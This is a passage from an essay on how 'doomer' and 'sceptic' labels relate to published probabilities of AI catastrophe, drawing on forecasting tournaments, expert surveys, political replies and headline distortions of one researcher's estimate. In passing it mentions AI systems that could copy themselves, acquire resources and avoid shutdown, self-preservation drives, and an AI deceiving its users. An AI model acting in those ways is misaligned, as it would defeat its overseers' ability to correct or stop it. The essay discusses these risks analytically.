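| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A Bayesian listener could use these results to decide which group's view of AI to trust. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes largely reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected, so together they are probably only slightly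 stronger evidence than one alone.

It is also mainly evidence about the speed of progress, and the groups disagreed about the danger too. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was then 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The same people's tournament forecasts for AI-caused extinction had been 0.225% and 2%. The comparison is rough because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. Still, agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive wouldn't be enough to make the groups agree on the danger.

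Outside AI, expecting fast technological progress made the experts' forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts on energy and experts on AI are mostly different people, so this doesn't invalidate the AI result, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from that result.

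Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but did not beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

The institute also compared each participant's forecasting accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence available on whether people with a high or low p(doom) are poor forecasters, and it doesn't support discounting either side. The evidence isn't very strong, because the questions also covered energy and weapons, and skill at forecasting two or three years ahead may not extend to 2100.

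### Sceptics and worried researchers

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion, bringing together 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 "AI concerned" participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had all put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks, both groups read, forecast, debated online and held video calls that paired a sceptic with a concerned participant.

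| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between the two groups' ranges can't show how far apart the camps are in general. The spread within each group is more informative. The highest sceptic's estimate was 20,000 times the lowest, while the concerned group's median was only about 170 times the sceptics'. In percentage points, however, the sceptics were all within 2 points of one another, and the concerned participants were spread over more than 50. A listener who knows that someone is a sceptic can infer that their estimate is low, but not whether it is one in fifty or one in a million.

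Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Much of the small convergence was therefore a response to the news.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and both could summarise the other side's main arguments well. This shows that people can understand an opposing view well and still reject the estimate that comes with it, which matters when interpreting reactions to a labelled speaker. However, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people may be able to list an opponent's arguments without understanding them deeply.

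It is not unusual for opponents who work together to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers researchers who had tested competing theories together. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### Why near-term evidence won't settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one member from each side, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

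The rule that a person's present belief must equal the average of their expected later beliefs limits how much any such question could move the sceptics in expectation. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can therefore think there is at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1%, since

10% × 1% = 0.1%

even if every other possibility takes them to zero. A surprising discovery could still change their mind a great deal, but they can't expect to make it.

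The two groups' best cruxes often differed. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Somebody who tries to persuade sceptics with the evidence that worries AI safety researchers may therefore achieve little, even if the sceptics trust the speaker.

### Different dates, different harms

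The groups sounded much more alike when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about other outcomes.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

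The severe harms were extinction, the population falling by half, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. This question changed both the outcome and the period, so we can't tell from it which change brought the groups' estimates closer together. The question about 60% of people dying changed only the outcome. With that change, the ratio between the groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. The longer period therefore probably explains much of the convergence, though including low well-being may have contributed.

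Other answers also suggest that timing is central to the disagreement. Asked by what year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Yet the two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive work this century. The sceptics seem to expect AI to reach that level long before it becomes the main force.

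A sceptic could therefore tell one journalist that the chance of catastrophe is about 0.1% and another that the chance of AI going terribly wrong is 30%, without contradiction. A journalist who printed only the second answer might well call the speaker a doomer. The label "sceptic" can also mislead people about what the speaker wants governments to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

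Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, have often died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation for the reliance on theory. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. If so, the concerned participants might be as suspicious of long arguments as anyone else when the subject isn't AI. Researchers could test this by asking both groups to assess theoretical arguments about something else.

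### Beliefs by profession

Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covered a broader range of AI specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Despite the title, none of the published questions asks for a probability. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the averages for five of them:

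| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

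The safety researchers differed noticeably from the other groups on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could switch AI off. The groups differed much less on self-preservation, and people in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

These comparisons rest on very few safety researchers. Field's percentages for each profession fit a sample of 86 people, 8 of whom worked on safety. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also attended the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey. If one person changed an answer from 1 to 5, a seven-person average would move by 0.57, more than the gap on self-preservation. On whether the risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average is 1.7 points below that of academics and 2 points below that of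 people in industry. One changed answer couldn't account for those gaps, but a group this small and closely connected can't represent the profession.

Field also found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool whose risks are overstated, and future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself and could cause a catastrophe. Field grouped statements that tended to go together, rather than sorting people, so the clusters only resemble camps. Some of the links between statements were weak. Field linked any two with a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

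Many people don't fit either cluster. Before the survey's reading task, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently take a risk seriously and think that others exaggerate it, but it would be hard to assign that person to a camp.

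Greater knowledge could be one reason to trust one camp more than another. Field found that 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Participants who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature.

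But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project remained sceptical after a median of 80 hours of work, which included reading the case for AI risk and questioning specialists. Field's own participants barely changed their minds after reading a short passage about AI. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with advanced machine learning concepts. A label may therefore give readers some idea of what a speaker has read, but it doesn't show whose estimate is better.

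### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey seems at first to show that hardly any AI researchers belong to the worried camp. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 of them what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse in general, 9% for misinformation and 7% for job losses. Karanam, one of the researchers, contrasted the results with the headlines about "doomers" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

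The survey shows that existential risk is rarely a researcher's main concern, but it doesn't measure how probable researchers think it is. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and widespread misinformation at 95% could reasonably name misinformation as their main concern. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half of the participating researchers put AI-caused extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Some answers about malicious use might also have concerned catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus. Only 11% of researchers named the most common concern, so 3% for existential risk is less extreme than it sounds.

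The headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* does not follow from the finding. The question allowed only one answer, so researchers who chose a different worry may also worry about an apocalypse. It would be useful to ask the same researchers for both their main worry and their probability of a defined catastrophe.

### What a label tells the listener

Labels track some real differences in belief. People who work on AI safety tend to give high estimates, partly because those who think the danger is small have less reason to choose the job. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, from 2021, covers 44 people working on long-term risks from AI. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future turns out drastically worse than it could have because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome doesn't require anyone to die. Their answers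 varied widely.

Fear of a label may also affect the numbers people give. A commenter on that survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier one, in case they made the community seem weird, but gave them anyway. A participant in the 2022 tournament who put AI-caused extinction at 22% suspected that others saw 10% as the "doomer" opinion and didn't want to go above it. These are only two people's impressions, but if they are right, some of the worried participants gave estimates lower than what they believed, and a listener who discounts those estimates for exaggeration would move even further from their real views.

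A listener who knows only that a speaker works on AI safety can reasonably expect a higher estimate than a superforecaster would give. But estimates vary widely within both groups, so this is a poor guess about any individual, and the listener does not need it once the speaker gives a number. The label would then justify discounting that number only if it predicted errors, and so far there is little sign that it does. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are some reason to trust them more about how fast AI will advance, but much less reason to prefer their view of what happens afterwards.

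The label is more useful when several members of a camp give similar estimates. One of the most informative questions for both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' project was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people expect their peers to respond to new information, though some may simply want to agree with them. In either case, members of a group don't reach their views independently. If the errors in *n* people's estimates have an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth about

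*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, ten AI safety researchers would count as fewer than two independent people. But superforecasters also talk to one another and share methods, so a listener who makes this correction for one group should make it for the other as well.

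## Labels and numbers in the public argument about AI

People often answer warnings about AI by describing who gives them, though a person's camp is a poor reason to discount their estimate. White House advisers, companies and President Trump have done this since 2025. Some of their replies also include reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, while others address only the motives of the people giving the warnings or the effects of their words.

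### "Doomer" as a reply to a forecast

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." His full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, gave reasons for this line, which sounds like a bare dismissal on its own. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. He replied that the top models had similar test scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he also acknowledged this could change.

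These were fair reasons to doubt that a single system would suddenly pull ahead, but they have little bearing on other routes to catastrophe. Terrorists could misuse a model even if it had four close competitors, and people could lose control of several systems as easily as one. Sacks called all of this "Doomer narratives", which made it look as if every argument had failed when only one had.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes both men and draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Somebody who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to give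 up that forecast because a model released in 2025 was disappointing. Krishnan's verdict was also premature. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was citing AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down. (The worried side can be just as personal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".)

Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires in the effective altruism movement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors have indeed spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and safety groups now also pay people who make popular videos. One such video drew 1.6 million views for ControlAI, a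 British campaign group whose own channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026.

It's less clear that this money explains the distrust. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. If donors had manufactured the distrust, people would probably worry most about what the donors worry about. Even if Sacks is right about the money, that is a reason to give less weight to the number of warnings, not to think the danger is small, because funding could produce many warnings whether or not the danger is real.

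In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", the Inquirer reports. A blog account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fortune (2026) quotes a milder remark by Lehane, that some of the conversation about AI "is not necessarily responsible". Fear of violence is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect how probable extinction is. Blaming doomers also leaves out the industry's own alarming forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

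In American election campaigns, super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums) have also called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Their backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers treat AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

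### The replies of September 2026

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". According to a Chinese news report, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”* (杨), Michael attributed the warning to fear of data centres and fear of change, which is a claim about the speakers' psychology. But he also gave a brief reason to expect a lower risk, arguing that free markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harm.

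Michael also had an interest, because he had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic and the two sides were in court. A reader who discounts an Anthropic researcher because of the company's planned share sale has a similar reason to discount Michael. The share sale is a weaker reason to discount Coxon, who left two months before his shares would have vested, but it still applies to Hubinger, who stayed.

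Trump replied on 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to restrain AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. On the Bayesian account, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests should usually count for more, but Trump treated the financial risk as a reason for suspicion. His suspicion can make sense if the rules would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, as the super PACs allege about Anthropic.

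Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference. His supporters can tell from this which side the warnings belong to. People who accept climate science might instead count the comparison in the warnings' favour.

In early November, Trump told *60 Minutes* that the dangers of AI were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The two statements may be consistent, since someone can think that extinction is a hoax and that hacking is a manageable risk.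 Trump gave no probability on either occasion, so it's unclear whether he had become more worried or only more willing to regulate.

### Labels from other directions

People other than accelerationists also dismiss forecasts of catastrophe. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with "imaginary doomsday scenarios" to notice a real one. Calling the scenarios imaginary doesn't show that they are improbable. The complaint also depends on a narrow idea of doom, because many forecasters would count a war started by AI between nuclear powers as an AI catastrophe.

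West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) rejects both the "doomsters" and the techno-optimists. It treats the doomsters as an offshoot of the techno-optimists, and their quarrel as a sectarian one between people who all expect enormous change soon. If so, agreement between the camps about the speed of progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have inherited the same assumption, although the assumption could still be true.

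Labels for the optimists are fairly common. In late 2023, an article from the University of Edinburgh called them "boomers", and Basu describes Trump as an accelerationist "from the start". Writers mostly use these labels to describe people's attitudes to progress, not to answer a low estimate of risk. These examples are too few to tell whether people use labels to dismiss low estimates as often as high ones.

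Examples like these show that people use labels as replies, but not how often they do it or how it affects listeners. Measuring the frequency would require a content analysis, in which researchers take a random sample of articles and posts about AI catastrophe and record whether each one labels the speaker, gives a probability and offers a reason for or against it. About 385 items would be enough to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points. The researchers would need to separate quotations from the writer's own words. For example, "doomers" in the headline of Basu's article is Axios's word and doesn't appear in any of the Trump posts that Basu quotes.

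Journalists can use "doomer" without dismissing the people it describes. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, calls their warnings "harder to dismiss". The word can also cover many people. Fortune (2026) defined the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That definition would include someone who expects mass unemployment but puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%.

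### How one estimate changed in the retelling

Hubinger's estimate shows that a number can change or disappear in headlines within a day or two, even when no one attaches a camp label to it. The chance was "more than 10%" in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and "10%" in Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. VandeHei and Allen's (2026) headline, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, gave no number.

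| Version | Chance that AI kills all humans | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post, as Constantin reports it | More than 10% | Next decade |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | None |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | 10 years |
| Maxwell, summary | 10% "without proper safeguards" | "In the future" |
| Scribner | "Non-zero" | Next decade |
| VandeHei and Allen, headline | "Could" | None |

A lower bound of 10% became an estimate of 10%, and then a "non-zero chance", which would also describe a chance of one in a billion. The condition about safeguards matters most. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 12% without proper safeguards and 1% with them, and thinks there is a 70% chance of having them, has an overall estimate of only 4.3%. A reader who saw only Maxwell's summary could therefore think Hubinger's overall estimate was well below 10%, while a reader of the CBS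 headline would know it was above 10%.

These headlines identify the speakers by their employer. Six days after publishing VandeHei and Allen's story about "insiders", Axios described Trump's attack on the same kind of warning as a "war on AI doomers". Comparing how readers responded to the two stories can't show the label's effect, though, because the second was mainly about Trump.

Some of the researchers who backed Coxon gave no number. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Journalists had less to distort than if he had given a number, but readers had to guess how large a risk he meant.

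### Lists of estimates, sorted and unsorted

Several journalists and campaigners publish lists of well-known people's p(doom). Scribner's list gives each person's job and mostly avoids naming camps. It puts Elon Musk at about 20% and Amodei at 10–25%. For Yann LeCun, it gives a comparison instead of a number: doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". How readers interpret this depends on how likely they think nuclear war is. Someone who puts that at 10% might take LeCun to mean 1%, which is a hundred times the 0.01% ceiling he gave in 2024.

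Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by their reasoning about whether external controls on AI are enough. The chart accompanies a book on extinction risk by William Leiss and Richard Smith, and has four groups:

- "Tractable": external control is sufficient.
- "Serious": the problem is solvable with effort.
- "Severe": external control is inadequate.
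- "Near-certain": alignment is unsolvable.

Sorting people by their reasons gives readers information that is missing from the estimates alone. One person may put the chance of catastrophe at 20% because they think the technical problem is solvable but expect companies to skimp on safety. Another may say 20% because they think no control would work but doubt that anyone will build systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A list ordered only by number would put them side by side, even though the first would want to make companies follow safety rules and the second would want to stop the technology being built.

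The names of the groups are less helpful, because they mix reasons with probabilities. Someone who believes that alignment is unsolvable but expects governments to ban dangerous systems in time might have a p(doom) of 30%. Calling that person "near-certain" would suggest a much higher figure. An estimate of 20% could also seem reassuring when grouped with the "severe" estimates and alarming when grouped with the "tractable" ones.

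The chart also marks conflicts of interest. In its legend, the mark applies to anyone who "builds or funds the systems in question", but in its notes, it applies to people who lead or co-founded companies building advanced AI. Hubinger helps build such systems at Anthropic but doesn't lead the company and didn't found it, so he would get the mark under the legend's definition but not under the one in the notes. Neither definition covers researchers whose salaries depend on donors who worry about AI, although these researchers have an interest too.

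Simon Fraser University explains that the mark isn't an accusation of dishonesty, and it doesn't indicate which way an estimate might be wrong. An executive could understate the risk to keep regulators away, or overstate it to make the product sound powerful. A reader who doesn't know which is more likely has a reason to give the estimate less weight, but not to adjust it up or down.

Averaging the estimates on a list works badly if the people on it have influenced one another. Suppose one researcher believes 10% and says so. A second would have said 30%, but hears the first and compromises on 20%. The published figures average 15%, although the two independent judgements average 20%, because the first researcher's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lists also leave out people who refuse to give a number, and their views may differ from those of the people who give one.

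### Is a p(doom) a membership badge?

Isaac King argues that the term p(doom) has become a sign of membership in one subculture, and he wants people trying to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe to stop using it. Members are pleased when somebody powerful uses the term, and some give a high number to show that they belong or to start a conversation. Opponents reply with "doomer", which catches on much more easily than any argument about probability. King thinks this exchange turns worried people into a single group that others can dismiss as soon as one member argues badly.

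Part of the public argument about AI concerns the term "p(doom)" rather than the size of the number. A person who says "my p(doom) is 2%" isn't very worried, but a listener might still place them in the camp just for using the subculture's vocabulary. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same 2% estimate with and without the term.

King also thinks that explicit probabilities put off general audiences because they add an unfamiliar way of talking to an unfamiliar danger. He recommends using ordinary language, for example saying that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. Coxon used almost the same image in a post that drew more than 150 million views. But Hubinger's number also made headlines, so the episode doesn't show that plain words work better. King described his argument as speculation, informed mostly by arguing on Twitter.

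A p(doom) can also mislead because it includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Someone who puts catastrophe at 30% if AI companies race ahead and 1% if they slow down, and who is 90% sure they will slow down, has a p(doom) of 3.9%. That number is low only because the speaker expects the companies to slow down, but a listener could easily hear it as an argument against slowing down and mistake the speaker for an accelerationist.

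Two people can give the same probability of AI catastrophe after learning very different things. One may have come down to 50% from 90% after reading about a promising safety technique, while the other came up from 10% after seeing an AI system deceive its users. The first person's evidence divided the odds of catastrophe by nine, and the second's multiplied them by nine. If they share only their current probabilities, they will think they agree and learn nothing from each other.

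Defenders of the term reply that speakers can easily add a definition or a condition, and that vague words are worse. "I'm worried about AI" doesn't specify an outcome or a date either, and it omits the probability. Speakers who are unsure can give a range. But these details can be lost when others report the estimate. Hubinger gave both a deadline and a probability, and some reports left out the deadline or changed the probability.

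Rough numbers can still identify a disagreement quickly. In a debate about AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark put p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball put it below 0.1%. That gap is so large that the exact definition of doom hardly matters, and it makes it much easier to see why they want different laws. The numbers are less useful when one person says 30% and another says 50%, because different definitions could account for the whole gap.

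### Yudkowsky's alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with high estimates, also dislikes being asked for a probability of AI catastrophe. In 2008 he advised against using intuition to produce what look like numerical probabilities, because he thought numbers should come from numbers. He would rather ask what minimum policy is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answer shows more about how a person thinks the world works.

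His question also has problems. Most policies would reduce the risk without eliminating it, so a person answering has to decide how small a risk counts as prevention, and that again requires a probability. Several policies might each be enough, in which case no single one is necessary. An answer of "none" could mean either that no policy is needed or that no policy would work. Those are the views of the two most opposed camps, and a p(doom) would distinguish them.

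It therefore seems better to ask both questions. The first would show how worried someone is, and the second what they think would help.

### Whether to drop "doomer"

The main objection to the label "doomer" is that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can revise that estimate as the evidence changes, but "I am a doomer" sounds like a fact about who they are. The investor Paul Graham has argued that people can't have a useful argument about anything that is part of their identity. If he is right, the label could make worried people slower to accept good news about AI and their opponents slower to accept bad news, because changing their minds would mean joining the other side.

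Some people accept the label "doomer." *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) explains why the writer Fernando Borretti went from being optimistic about AI to extremely concerned. For subjects such as economics and alignment, it describes what he used to believe and what changed his mind. Readers can check those reasons whatever they think of doomers. His case doesn't refute the identity argument, though, because he changed his mind before accepting the label. If the argument is right, he would now find it harder to change back.

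Others use "doomer" for people they partly agree with. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus applies it to people who think artificial general intelligence is close. He shares their wish to prepare for the future, and writes in a note at the end that he is not a "doomer" but wants society to work much harder on AI safety. So for Marcus the label depends mainly on when someone expects powerful AI, while Russell says that timing was never the point. A listener who applies one man's definition to the other will misjudge what the other believes.

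However, a movement that campaigns for new laws needs a name, and the alternatives are also awkward. "AI pessimist" would include critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are critical of the AI industry and even more critical of predictions that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky gave up on "AI safety" because he thought it had come to cover too many other subjects. His replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. A new name might not stay neutral either, because opponents could use it with the same contempt.

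A journalist reporting one person's estimate rarely needs a group name. CBS News introduced Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher and gave his number, which told readers where he works without placing him in a camp. That description isn't neutral either, as the people who took his post for marketing showed, but readers can check it.
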